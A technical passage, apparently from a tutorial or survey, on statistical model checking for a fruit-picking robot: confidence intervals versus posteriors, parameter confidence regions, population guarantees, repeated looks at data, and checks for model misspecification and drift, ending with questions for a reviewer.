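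Neither statement implies the other. For example, a procedure could ignore the data and report that the mission success probability is between 0 and 1 in 95% of uses, and exactly 0.3 in the other 5%. This procedure has 95% coverage, but an engineer who gets the answer 0.3 has no reason to believe it. Useful procedures are far more sensible, but their 95% is still an average over data sets, not the probability that the answer from a particular data set is correct.

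An engineer who has to decide about one robot and can defend a prior needs the first statement, because they must weigh the consequences of a wrong approval against the probability that it is wrong. A certification body that judges robots from many manufacturers usually needs the second, because each manufacturer would prefer a favourable prior, and a limit on the error rate avoids a dispute over which prior to use. Like the error bound for the Bayes factor, this limits the share of unfit robots that pass, but not the share of passing robots that are unfit.

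### An interval for each parameter

To compute an interval for a property, Alasmari and colleagues calculate a confidence interval for each unknown parameter, derive a formula for the property by parametric model checking, and then find the range of the formula over the parameter intervals.

The Clopper–Pearson interval is a good choice for the first stage. It excludes values of a that would make the observed count too unlikely. For 38 successes in 40 positioning attempts, its lower end is the value of a below which 38 or more successes would be too unlikely, and its upper end is the value above which 38 or fewer would be.

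Both intervals have to contain their parameters, so the engineer divides the permitted error between them. If each interval misses in at most 2.5% of uses, at least one misses in at most 5% of uses. This is the union bound, which adds the two error rates and holds even if the errors are related. The intervals are 0.812 to 0.996 for a and 0.697 to 0.963 for q.

The success probability rises with both parameters, so the formula gives its lowest value, 0.65, at the lower ends of both parameters' intervals and its highest, 0.98, at the upper ends. The table compares this range with two others and shows how many missions, in the same proportions as the log, each method would need before the lower end of its range reached 0.8.

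| Method | 95% interval for mission success | Missions needed |
|---|---|---|
| posterior from uniform priors | 0.73 to 0.93 | about 95 |
| Clopper–Pearson on whole missions, ignoring the model | 0.72 to 0.96 | about 140 |
| intervals for a and q, put through the formula | 0.65 to 0.98 | about 205 |

The last interval is 1.7 times as wide as the posterior's. Most of the extra width comes from the corner of the box where a and q both take their least favorable values. That combination is much less plausible than either value alone, but the calculation gives it just as much weight. Using the model even gives a worse answer than counting successful missions.

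The model does help when it breaks a rare event into common ones. For the vehicle with three independent sensors, 10,000 encounters with about 100 misses per sensor give an upper limit of 1.9 crashes per million encounters. Even without a prior, this takes far fewer encounters than a pass-or-fail test.

The type of interval also matters. The textbook Wald interval (the observed frequency plus or minus about two standard errors) shrinks to a single point if every attempt succeeds. At a = 0.95 this happens in 13% of logs with 40 attempts, so a 95% Wald interval misses the true value at least that often. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* classes it as unsound and recommends Clopper–Pearson. Intervals based on Hoeffding's inequality are sound but wide, and would only show that a is at least 0.72. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking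 of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that the Clopper–Pearson interval always lies inside the Hoeffding one.

A sound interval also gives a test of the requirement. The robot meets it if the whole interval is above 0.8 and fails it if the whole interval is below 0.8. Otherwise the answer is "unknown", as it is for all three rows of the table.

For larger models, finding the range of the formula is an optimisation problem, and the computed intervals can behave unexpectedly. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes cases where intervals from FACT, the tool that Alasmari and colleagues build on, did not widen as the confidence level rose. The suspected cause is that the optimiser handles very small probabilities poorly. Alasmari and colleagues also note that extra observations occasionally widen an interval slightly. They consider this harmless because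 the intervals are conservative, but it makes the width a poor measure of how much the engineer has learned.

### Turning intervals into a region of parameter values

The box method also wastes information when several transitions depend on the same parameters. To address this, Schnitzer and colleagues (2026) pool the counts of transitions with the same expression and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for each distinct expression. Each interval constrains the parameters, and the parameter values that satisfy all the constraints form a confidence region.

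Take their Mars rover, whose two channels have unknown reliabilities θ₁ and θ₂, and suppose it has collected data at two positions, with these made-up results:

0.78 ≤ 0.9θ₁ + 0.1θ₂ ≤ 0.82

0.38 ≤ 0.1θ₁ + 0.9θ₂ ≤ 0.42

The two constraints confine (θ₁, θ₂) to a small parallelogram around (0.85, 0.35). The rover has never sent a message from a third position, where both weights are 0.5, but adding the two constraints and halving the result shows that a message gets through there with probability between 0.58 and 0.62. A method that treats the positions separately can only bound this probability between 0 and 1.

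The coverage guarantee carries over from the intervals to the region. If there are m unknown expressions and the total permitted error probability is δ, each interval is allowed δ/m. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the intervals contain the true values of their expressions, so the true parameters satisfy every constraint and lie in the region. Dividing the error among many intervals widens each one only modestly. The smallest rover model has 643 distinct expressions, so at δ = 0.001 each interval is allowed an error probability of about 1.6 in a million. Each interval then extends about 4.8 standard errors on each side, compared with 3.3 if there were only one expression.

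For the robot, a and q have separate constraints, so the region is the box from before, and we can treat it like any other box in parameter synthesis. Its lower corner violates the requirement and its upper corner satisfies it, so the box is undecided.

### Making the worst case computable

The next task is to find a strategy that does well for every parameter value in the region. The same θ₁ and θ₂ apply at every position, so the worst case has to use one pair of values throughout. Finding the best strategy under this coupling is NP-hard in general. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore propose three ways to enlarge the set of possible models so that the problem becomes manageable.

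- **A free choice in each state.** The worst case may use a different point of the region for each state and action. This requires solving a small linear program (an optimisation with linear constraints) for each state and action, over and over.
- **An interval per expression.** Two linear programs find the lowest and highest value of each expression over the region. The result is an ordinary interval model, which existing algorithms solve quickly.
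- **An interval per parameter.** The program encloses the region in a box and calculates every expression's range from the box. This is the cheapest option if there are few parameters, but it can lose a lot.

In the rover example, the enclosing box runs from 0.825 to 0.875 for θ₁ and from 0.325 to 0.375 for θ₂. At the first position, this box allows probabilities from 0.775 to 0.825, a wider interval than the one obtained directly from the data.

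If a transition probability contains a product such as θ₁θ₂, the method replaces the product with a new variable and bounds it with four linear inequalities, known as a McCormick envelope. Tighter bounds on the variables give a tighter envelope, so the program alternates between tightening the bounds and recomputing the envelope until the bounds stop improving.

If the region contains the true parameters, every enlarged set contains the true system. The lowest value that a strategy achieves over the set is therefore a lower bound on its value in the real system, with probability at least 1 − δ. This holds for all strategies at once, because the bound can fail only if the region misses the true parameters. An engineer can thus compute the strategy from the same data without losing the guarantee.

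### Results of the 2026 method

Schnitzer and colleagues tested the method on six kinds of model. They simulated 100,000 traces with random actions, set δ to 0.001, and limited each run to two hours. The bounds below are for the strategy that is best in the true model. The baseline computes one interval per expression directly from the pooled counts.

| Model and quantity | States | Baseline | Interval per expression, from the region | Free choice in each state |
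|---|---|---|---|---|
| aircraft, probability of avoiding a collision | 294,458 | 0.628 to 0.92 (688 s) | 0.754 to 0.85 (883 s) | 0.769 to 0.838 (4,464 s) |
| Mars rover, small grid, probability of success | 191,868 | 0 to 0.797 (92 s) | 0.488 to 0.515 (115 s) | timed out |
| Mars rover, large grid, probability of success | 1,749,083 | 0 to 0.877 (2,169 s) | 0.599 to 0.635 (2,306 s) | timed out |
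| betting game, expected coins | 93,825 | 17.5 to 263 (25 s) | 56.5 to 65.5 (53 s) | 56.5 to 65.5 (38 s) |
| underwater glider, expected travel time | 4,757 | 66.4 to 35,254 (53 s) | 75.6 to 76 (49 s) | timed out |
| two betting games at once, expected coins | 151,556 | 13 to 110 (21 s) | timed out | timed out |

For the rover, the baseline can't rule out that failure is certain, while the region narrows the answer to within three or four percentage points in about the same time. This is probably because random actions leave many positions with few samples. The baseline's intervals are wide at those positions, whereas the region also uses data from other positions.

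Using an interval per expression suits the two simultaneous betting games poorly, because the model has 185,209 distinct expressions and would need about 370,000 linear programs. Using an interval per parameter took 666 seconds and gave bounds of 25.4 to 31.7. But in a model of customer engagement, where five unknown weights must add up to 1, an interval per parameter gave bounds of 24 to 687 on an expected cost, because a box around the weights drops that constraint. The baseline had already narrowed the expected cost to between 39.1 and 45.4.

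Schnitzer and colleagues also compared their regions with ellipsoids, a standard alternative from reinforcement learning. They say their regions are consistently tighter, and in most cases they are. But on the largest aircraft model, deriving an interval for each expression from the ellipsoid gave 0.768 to 0.844, slightly narrower than the 0.754 to 0.85 in the table.

In practice nobody knows the best strategy in the true model, so a more realistic test has the program learn a strategy as the traces come in. On smaller models, the region-based methods certified the same performance as the baseline with as little as a tenth of the traces.

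These gains depend on the expressions being right. If the rover's weights are wrong, the region may be reassuringly small but exclude the true system. Sometimes the constraints contradict each other and leave the region empty, which is a useful warning.

### When the parameters vary from system to system

So far the robot has had one true a and one true q. When a manufacturer ships thousands of robots, these values vary because the grippers and the orchards differ slightly. The manufacturer then wants to know what share of the robots meets the requirement.

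That share is the integral of f(θ) over the distribution of θ in the population. It has the same form as the confidence integral, but the population distribution describes how real robots differ, whereas the posterior describes an engineer's uncertainty about one robot. The manufacturer needs to be able to draw from the population distribution but doesn't need to know it.

If 90 randomly chosen robots all meet the requirement, the manufacturer can state with 99% confidence that at least 95% of all robots do. If the share were lower, the probability of 90 passes in a row would be below 0.95⁹⁰, which is just under 0.01. Raising the confidence to 99.99% takes 180 robots, all of which must pass.

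Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2021) develop this idea in *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs* using the scenario approach, a technique from optimisation that replaces infinitely many constraints with a finite random sample. Their example is a drone that carries a package through a valley in weather that changes from day to day. They draw N sets of weather parameters, check the model for each with an ordinary model checker, and count the failures. A formula then turns N and the number of failures into a lower bound on the share of days when the drone can meet its requirement.

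The number of samples needed doesn't depend on the number of states or parameters, because each sample contributes only a pass or a fail. The drone model has 900 random parameters, far more than parameter synthesis can usually handle. With a uniform distribution over weather conditions, 5,000 samples were enough to establish with 99.99% confidence that the drone can reach its goal with probability at least 0.9 on at least 90.6% of days. When the wind favoured one direction, this lower bound on the share of days was about 77%. A full run took 9.5 minutes.

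Their formula for a fixed requirement gives a looser bound than necessary. With 20 failures in 100 samples, it gives a lower bound of 0.654 at 90% confidence. Since each sample passes or fails independently, a one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound is also valid, and it gives 0.74. The difference becomes small with thousands of samples.

The bigger limitation is that the result assumes the drone's operator knows each day's weather parameters exactly and can choose a new strategy each day. It therefore concerns only whether a good strategy exists on a given day. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2023), in *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, look for a single strategy that doesn't require knowing the parameters. They sample parameter sets and choose the strategy whose worst result across the samples is best.

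A simple way to do this is to merge the samples into an interval for each transition. The result is usually too pessimistic, because the worst case may then include wind that blows the drone left at one moment and right at the next, which doesn't happen on any real day. Rickard and colleagues instead treat the problem as a game against the samples, or improve a randomised strategy step by step. They avoid strategies with unlimited memory, which can do best on the sampled days but tend to do worse on new ones.

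### Certified strategies for unseen environments

Both of these methods assume that the parameters of each sampled system are known, but a manufacturer with 90 robots normally has only a log from each. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) uses traces from several randomly drawn environments to handle uncertainty about both the distribution of parameters and their values in each environment.

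1. They divide the environments into a training set and a verification set.
2. They use the training set to learn one strategy. Any learning method will do, because the guarantee does not depend on it.
3. For each verification environment, they compute intervals from its traces and find the strategy's worst performance within those intervals. This gives a lower bound that is right with probability at least 1 − γ.
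4. They take the lowest of these bounds as the certified performance, and calculate a limit on the risk that a new environment gives a worse result.

The experiments used 300 verification environments in most cases, up to a million traces for each, γ = 0.0001 and an overall confidence of 99%. If the performance in each environment were known exactly, 300 environments would limit the risk to 0.015. But the chance that all 300 bounds are right is only about 97%, below the required 99%. The method therefore allows for a few wrong bounds, which raises the reported risk limit to 0.027.

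For a version of the drone model, the certified probability of reaching the goal was 0.710, and the true lowest value among the sampled environments was 0.711. The strategy fell short of the certified value in 0.3% of 1,000 new environments, below the risk limit of 2.7%. Firewire, a communication protocol with 80,980 states, had only 150 verification environments and a risk limit of 5.5%.

An engineer who thinks the worst environments are too unusual to matter can discard some of them. This raises the certified performance, but discarding the worst five of 300 also raises the risk limit to 0.052, and discarding ten raises it to 0.075.

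A guarantee for a population gives little information about any one member. If 95% of robots meet the requirement, a buyer may still have one that doesn't, and only that robot's own log can reveal this. The population figures are still useful when assessing a single robot, as evidence for the prior.

### Looking at growing data more than once

Engineers usually look at the data more than once. The posterior needs no correction for this, as the discussion of stopping rules explained, but a coverage guarantee normally applies to a single look at a data set whose size the engineer fixed in advance. After ten looks, the chance that at least one of the ten 95% intervals misses the true value is 19%, the same as the chance of a meaningless verdict in the discussion of stopping rules.

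VERACITY, for example, recomputes its intervals after every round of tests and stops as soon as they show whether the requirements are met. In the tele-assistance case study it ran for 11 rounds. Every round uses the full 95% level, which therefore applies to each round rather than to the final verdict. The conservative intervals offset some of the extra risk of error from repeated checking, but nobody has shown that they offset all of it.

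The simplest correction divides the permitted error among the looks. With a budget of 150,000 and rounds of 5,000, VERACITY can run at most 30 rounds. An error of 0.17% per round would restore the 5% limit, but the intervals would need about 2.6 times as much data to be as narrow as before. If the number of looks has no limit, the k-th look can have an error of δ/(k(k + 1)), because these shares add up to δ. Looking only when the data have doubled keeps k small, so even after a thousandfold increase in data the interval is only about 1.8 times as wide as an uncorrected one.

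A **confidence sequence** is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that all contain the true value at the same time with probability at least 1 − δ. An engineer can therefore check the interval after every mission and stop collecting data for any reason, and the guarantee still holds. The intervals are somewhat wider than an interval for a single sample size fixed in advance.

A subtler version of the same problem arises when earlier data affect what is collected next. In their online experiments, Schnitzer and colleagues recompute the model whenever the count for some state and action doubles, and use the new model to decide where to go next. The number of samples of each transition then depends on earlier outcomes, but a Clopper–Pearson interval assumes that the number was fixed, and their theorem assumes independent samples. The robot's log has a mild form of this problem, since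 a failed pick can lead to another pick. Bench tests with a planned number of attempts avoid it.

If engineers adjust a certified strategy after a disappointing result and retest it on the same 300 verification environments, they have in effect trained on those environments, and the 99% no longer applies. They need new environments to test the adjusted strategy.

### The approaches side by side

The number of missions for the robot is how many are needed for the lower end of a 95% interval to reach 0.8. The other figures come from the studies above.

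| Approach | Must assume | Result | Data | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| posterior and feasible set | a prior, the right model structure | probability that this system meets the requirement | about 95 robot missions | as far as synthesis can go, usually few parameters |
| interval per parameter, put through the formula | the right structure, planned sample sizes | interval for this system's success probability | about 205 robot missions | models whose formula is short enough to compute |
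| region of parameter values | the right expressions, independent samples | strategy for this system with a guaranteed minimum | 100,000 traces | 1.7 million states with 6 parameters |
| scenario approach with known parameters | random draws from the population, parameters measured exactly | minimum share of systems that can meet the requirement | 90 systems without a failure for a 95% share, 5,000 samples for the drone | 900 parameters |
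| certified strategy from traces | random draws of environments, known transitions | one strategy, a guaranteed minimum and the risk of falling below it | 300 environments with up to a million traces each | 81,000 states |

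## Checking the model and noticing when the answer is wrong

The posterior and the coverage guarantee both assume that some value of the parameters makes the model match the real system. If this assumption fails, more data can make a wrong answer look more certain.

### A robot that passes and shouldn't

Suppose a failed pick tends to push the fruit behind a branch, so the first pick succeeds with probability 0.8 and every later pick with probability 0.2. Positioning succeeds with probability 0.95, and the robot still retries half the time.

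Once the robot has gone back for a retry, the earlier formula applies with q = 0.2, so the mission succeeds from there with probability 0.19/0.62, or about 0.306. The whole mission succeeds with probability

0.95 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.306) ≈ 0.789

This robot misses its requirement of 0.8.

To save time, the engineer records only the first two steps of each mission, the positioning attempt and the first pick. This looks reasonable because the engineer's model uses a single q for first picks and retries. Polgreen and colleagues also present drawing conclusions from short traces as an advantage of the method, and some of their 2017 experiments used two-step traces. The estimates approach a = 0.95 and q = 0.8, which give a success probability of 0.840. The table shows typical results from uniform priors.

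| Two-step traces | Posterior mean of mission success | Standard deviation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.83 | 0.034 | 0.79 |
| 400 | 0.84 | 0.017 | 0.98 |
| 10,000 | 0.84 | 0.003 | above 0.999 |

After 10,000 traces, the true value is about 15 standard deviations from the posterior mean. An interval with a coverage guarantee would also narrow around 0.84, because the guarantee holds only for first picks.

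As with the fruit hidden by leaves, recording whole missions corrects the prediction. The pooled success rate of all picks is then about 0.72, and the formula gives 0.789. But the model is still wrong about first attempts. It predicts that 68% of missions succeed on the first attempt, when 76% actually do. An engineer who required 70% first-attempt success would therefore reject a robot that meets the requirement.

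Statisticians call a value like 0.72, which is the success rate of neither first picks nor retries, **pseudo-true**. *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2025) explains that the posterior concentrates on the parameters whose predictions are closest to the real data in Kullback–Leibler divergence, and that these parameters may have no useful meaning. *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* (2026) adds that settling on a pseudo-true value requires still believing that the model's error is as small as possible, even after the data have shown that the model is badly wrong.

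Polgreen and colleagues could not have found this problem in their experiments, because they simulated every test system from the same parametric model that they then fitted. Their error figures therefore measure only the effect of limited data.

### Wrongly shared parameters

No test on the two-step traces can detect the difference between first picks and retries, because the traces contain no retries. The warning sign is in the counts before pooling, which after 400 traces would show about 380 first picks and no retries.

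Once the log contains retries, the engineer can compare a model with one q against a model with separate success probabilities for first and later picks. With a uniform prior, the probability of a particular sequence of s successes in n picks is 1/((n + 1) × C(n, s)), where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s items from n. The Bayes factor is the ratio of the probabilities of the data under the two models.

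The original log of 38 missions has 32 successes in 36 first picks and 1 success in 2 later picks. Its Bayes factor is 1.5 in favour of separate parameters, which is almost no evidence. A typical log of 100 whole missions from the robot in this section has 76 successes in 95 first picks and 3 in 15 later picks, which gives a factor of about 7,600. Detecting a smaller difference between the two success rates takes far more missions.

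### Missing memory and hidden states

The retry problem is an example of memory, since the outcome of a pick depends on what happened before the robot reached "picking". General tests can look for memory without a specific suspicion about its source. One of them uses the fact that squaring a Markov chain's one-step transition matrix gives its two-step transition probabilities. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026), which fits Markov chains to regimes that language models move between, measures the gap between the squared matrix and the observed two-step frequencies, and compares it with the gap in shuffled sequences. It also checks whether a model in which the next state depends on the last two states fits well enough to justify its extra parameters.

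*Measuring the Unmeasurable* combines a memory test of this second kind with a comparison of predicted and observed times to success, and accepts a chain only if it passes both. On 15 simulated data sets in which the next state depended on the last two, the memory test rejected every chain but the comparison of times rejected none, so a check on overall outcomes can miss memory completely. On 30 data sets from true Markov chains, the combined test rejected none.

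The memory tests would miss the problem in the robot. The state before "picking" is always "positioning", so the last two states are the same for a first pick and a retry. The two-step frequencies also match the square of the transition matrix. The difference appears only over three steps. The real robot goes from "deciding" to "success" in exactly three steps with probability 0.095, while the model fitted to whole missions predicts 0.342. An engineer who knows the machine can find the problem faster by asking whether a pick's outcome depends on the attempt number.

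The usual fix is to add the relevant history to the state. The survey *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends merging past observations into the state and using hypothesis tests to decide how many to include. For the robot, separate states for first and later picks, each with its own parameter, are enough.

Sometimes the history matters only because it carries information about something the log doesn't record. *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that noise or partial observation can make the recorded data depend on the past even when the underlying system does not. A model with hidden states can represent this. *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (2026) treats a language model as having several hidden states with different success probabilities, and estimates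 how likely it is to stay in each state from one task to the next. A high probability of staying means that good and bad spells persist. A model with too few hidden states will miss this pattern, but adding too many makes it fit noise.

### Parameters that drift

All these models also assume that the probabilities stay the same over time. Suppose the gripper makes 1,000 picks with a success rate of 85%, then a worn pad lowers the rate to 65% for the next 200. The pooled rate over all 1,200 picks is still 82%. With a = 0.95, the confidence is above 0.999, although the robot now completes only 74% of its missions.

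*Interval Change-Point Detection for Runtime Probabilistic Model Checking* (Zhao, Calinescu and colleagues, 2020) presents a detector for changes in a system's parameters. It uses a set of priors, and the interval they give widens when the data conflict with the experts' guesses. This widening triggers a longer calculation that estimates when the change happened and derives new priors from the data after that point.

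In their simulations the probability started at 0.3, the prior guesses ran from 0.2 to 0.4, and the change began after observation 500.

| Change in the probability | Detected at observation | Estimated start |
|---|---|---|
| jump to 0.7 | 690 | 504 |
| jump to 0.5 | 976 | 492 |
| jump to 0.4 | never | none |
| jump to 0.7, back after 400 observations | 623 | 499 |
| jump to 0.7, back after 100 observations | never | none |
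| gradual rise to 0.7 over 400 observations | 1,003 | 651 |

The delays occur because the detector averages all the observations so far, and this average has to rise above 0.4. After a jump to 0.7 that takes about 170 more observations, and after a jump to 0.5 it takes about 500. After a jump to 0.4, the average approaches 0.4 but is very unlikely to exceed it.

Limiting the detector to the latest 500 observations let it find the jump to 0.4, at observation 924. Narrower priors let it find the start of the change that lasted 100 observations. But with both settings, the detector raised four false alarms on a parameter that never changed.

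They also simulated an underwater vehicle whose sensor slowed from six readings per second to two after 300 seconds. The detector detected the change at 358 seconds and estimated that it had happened at 299. The vehicle could then switch to another sensor configuration and resurvey the stretch it had covered poorly in between. An engineer with a finished log can use a simpler method and compare the counts from earlier and later missions, as with first picks and retries.

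### Transitions that never occur in the traces

Suppose the engineer corrects the model by giving later picks their own success probability r, but still records only two-step traces. The posterior for r is then the same as its prior. If a is known to be 0.95 and q to be 0.8, the mission meets its requirement when r is at least 0.295. Under a uniform prior on r, the confidence settles at about 0.71, however many traces the engineer adds. Under the Beta(7, 3) prior, it settles at about 0.996.

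The warning sign is a confidence that stops changing as data arrive but jumps when the prior changes. To find the parameters responsible, the engineer can compare each posterior with its prior and note how many observations each parameter has. If the property depends on a parameter with no data, the engineer can collect some by making the relevant event happen, in this case by letting the robot retry.

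### Traces from different conditions

The robot may behave differently on the farm than it did in a log recorded on a test bench, in a calm week or with a careful operator. The engineer can split the counts by place, weather and operator, and compare them as above. The method of Peper and colleagues makes this comparison for vision systems.

Groups of missions can reveal that conditions varied even when nobody recorded them. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* proves that if runs in a group share a hidden condition, they all succeed at least as often as independent runs would. Suppose the robot succeeds in 95% of missions on calm days and 65% on windy days, with equal numbers of each. The average is 80%, so ten independent missions would all succeed about 11% of the time, but ten missions on the same day would all succeed on about 31% of days.

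Variation in conditions also reduces the amount of evidence. A log of 38 missions from one calm afternoon provides much evidence about calm afternoons and little about the season. The model assumes that the missions are independent, so the posterior is just as narrow as it would be if they had come from 38 different days.

### When no parameter value fits

The confidence region of Schnitzer and colleagues contains the parameter values consistent with all the learned intervals, and it can also be used to test the model. If the model is right, the region excludes the true parameters with probability at most δ, so the probability that it is empty is also at most δ. An empty region is therefore evidence against the model at significance level δ.

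In its usual form, the region for the robot has one interval for a and one for q, so some pair of values always satisfies both and the region can't be empty. The intervals can contradict each other only when there are more of them than parameters, as in the Mars rover, where many positions constrain the same two channels.

Pooling first picks and retries also hides errors, because it gives a single interval around 0.72. If the engineer computes separate intervals from the log of 100 whole missions at δ = 0.05, the interval for first picks starts at about 0.68 and the interval for retries ends at about 0.54. No single q lies in both, so the test rejects the model.

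The model can be wrong even when the region is not empty. Suppose the interval for later picks had reached 0.70. The region would then contain only values of q from 0.68 to 0.70, and the engineer might mistake a near-contradiction for a precise estimate. *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* describes the same effect in another statistical setting, where one way of allowing for misspecification gives narrower sets as the evidence against the model grows.

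When the region is empty, Schnitzer and colleagues use the intervals they learned directly from the samples, without requiring one set of parameters to explain them all. These intervals always admit at least one model. The bounds are wider, but they no longer depend on the relationships that the data contradicted. An engineer who suspects the pooling itself is wrong should recompute these intervals from unpooled counts, because intervals computed from pooled counts would still contain the error.

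### Predicting missions the model has not seen

A **predictive check** simulates data from the fitted model and compares them with real data, most commonly the same data used for the fit. *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* (2022) explains that this common version uses the data twice, so it doesn't have reliable error rates. This version would be nearly useless for the robot, since a single q fitted to whole missions reproduces their success rate almost automatically.

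*Holdout predictive checks for Bayesian model criticism* (2019) instead computes the posterior from one part of the data and uses it to predict the other part. The steps for the robot are as follows.

1. Set aside some whole missions before fitting anything.
2. Draw a and q from the posterior and simulate the same number of missions. Repeat this a few thousand times.
3. For each simulated set, record the success rate and a few other summaries, such as how often missions succeed after a retry.
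4. Find where the real missions fall among the simulated results. A real value in the far tail is evidence against the model.

Suppose the engineer fits the model to 400 two-step traces and sets aside 100 whole missions to test it. The model predicts about 84 successes, with a standard deviation of 4. The real system would typically succeed in 79, which is not unusual under the model. Even with 400 held-out missions, the gap would typically be only about two standard deviations.

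The missions with a retry are much more informative. About ten of the 100 would include one, and the model predicts that eight of those ten succeed. In reality, typically only three would, and under the model, the probability of three or fewer successes is less than one in a thousand.

Every check should still include the directly measured success rate, because it is the quantity the farm cares about and doesn't depend on the model. The engineer should also choose summaries for the parts of the model that had the least data. *Prior-Posterior Derived-Predictive Consistency Checks for Post-Estimation Calculated Quantities of Interest (QOI-Check)* (2024) describes the same procedure without any data, which here means simulating missions from the prior and checking whether they look plausible.

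If the check fails and the engineer changes the model, the held-out missions have influenced the new model, so testing it requires new missions.

### Learned components

Neural networks and language models make most of these failures more likely because their error rates depend on the inputs, and the inputs change. Suppose a camera network misreads 5% of bright images and 40% of dark ones. If one image in ten is dark, the overall error rate is 8.5%. If half are dark in winter, it is 22.5%, although the network hasn't changed. Separate parameters for bright and dark images solve this only if the engineer also updates the share of each. Monitoring the mix of inputs therefore helps, and it doesn't require labels showing whether the network was right.

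Retraining changes a component on a known date, and the engineer can then use the old counts at most as a weak prior. A component that another company runs may change without notice, so the engineer needs a change detector or regular tests on a fixed set of inputs to check whether its counts still apply.

For agents built on language models, the chain depends on how the recorded steps are clustered. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* recommends reporting the features, the number of states and the results of both fit tests with every estimate. If a test fails, it advises splitting the traces, changing the features or using a richer model before drawing conclusions about reliability.

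### Questions for a reviewer

Someone who receives a report such as "the robot meets its requirement with confidence 0.98" can ask the following.

1. What exactly is the requirement, and under which strategy must it hold?
2. Which probabilities did the engineer fix as constants, and what evidence supports each one?
3. For every shared parameter, how many observations came from each transition before pooling?
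4. Which parameters have few observations or none, and how far does the confidence move under another reasonable prior?
5. When, where and with which software version did the engineer record the traces? Did anyone choose which runs to keep?
6. Do the early and late parts of the log give similar estimates?
7. Has anyone tested whether outcomes depend on the past, going back far enough to include a retry?
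8. How does the predicted success rate compare with the rate in whole missions that the engineer held out, both overall and in missions that took an unusual path?
9. How much posterior probability lies in undecided regions, and how large is the sampling error?
10. What rule decided when to stop collecting data, and did the engineer choose it in advance?
11. Did any check fail along the way? If so, what did the engineer change, and which new data tested the change?

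For the robot with the two-step traces, question 3 is enough to stop the approval. The answer is 380 first picks and no retries.
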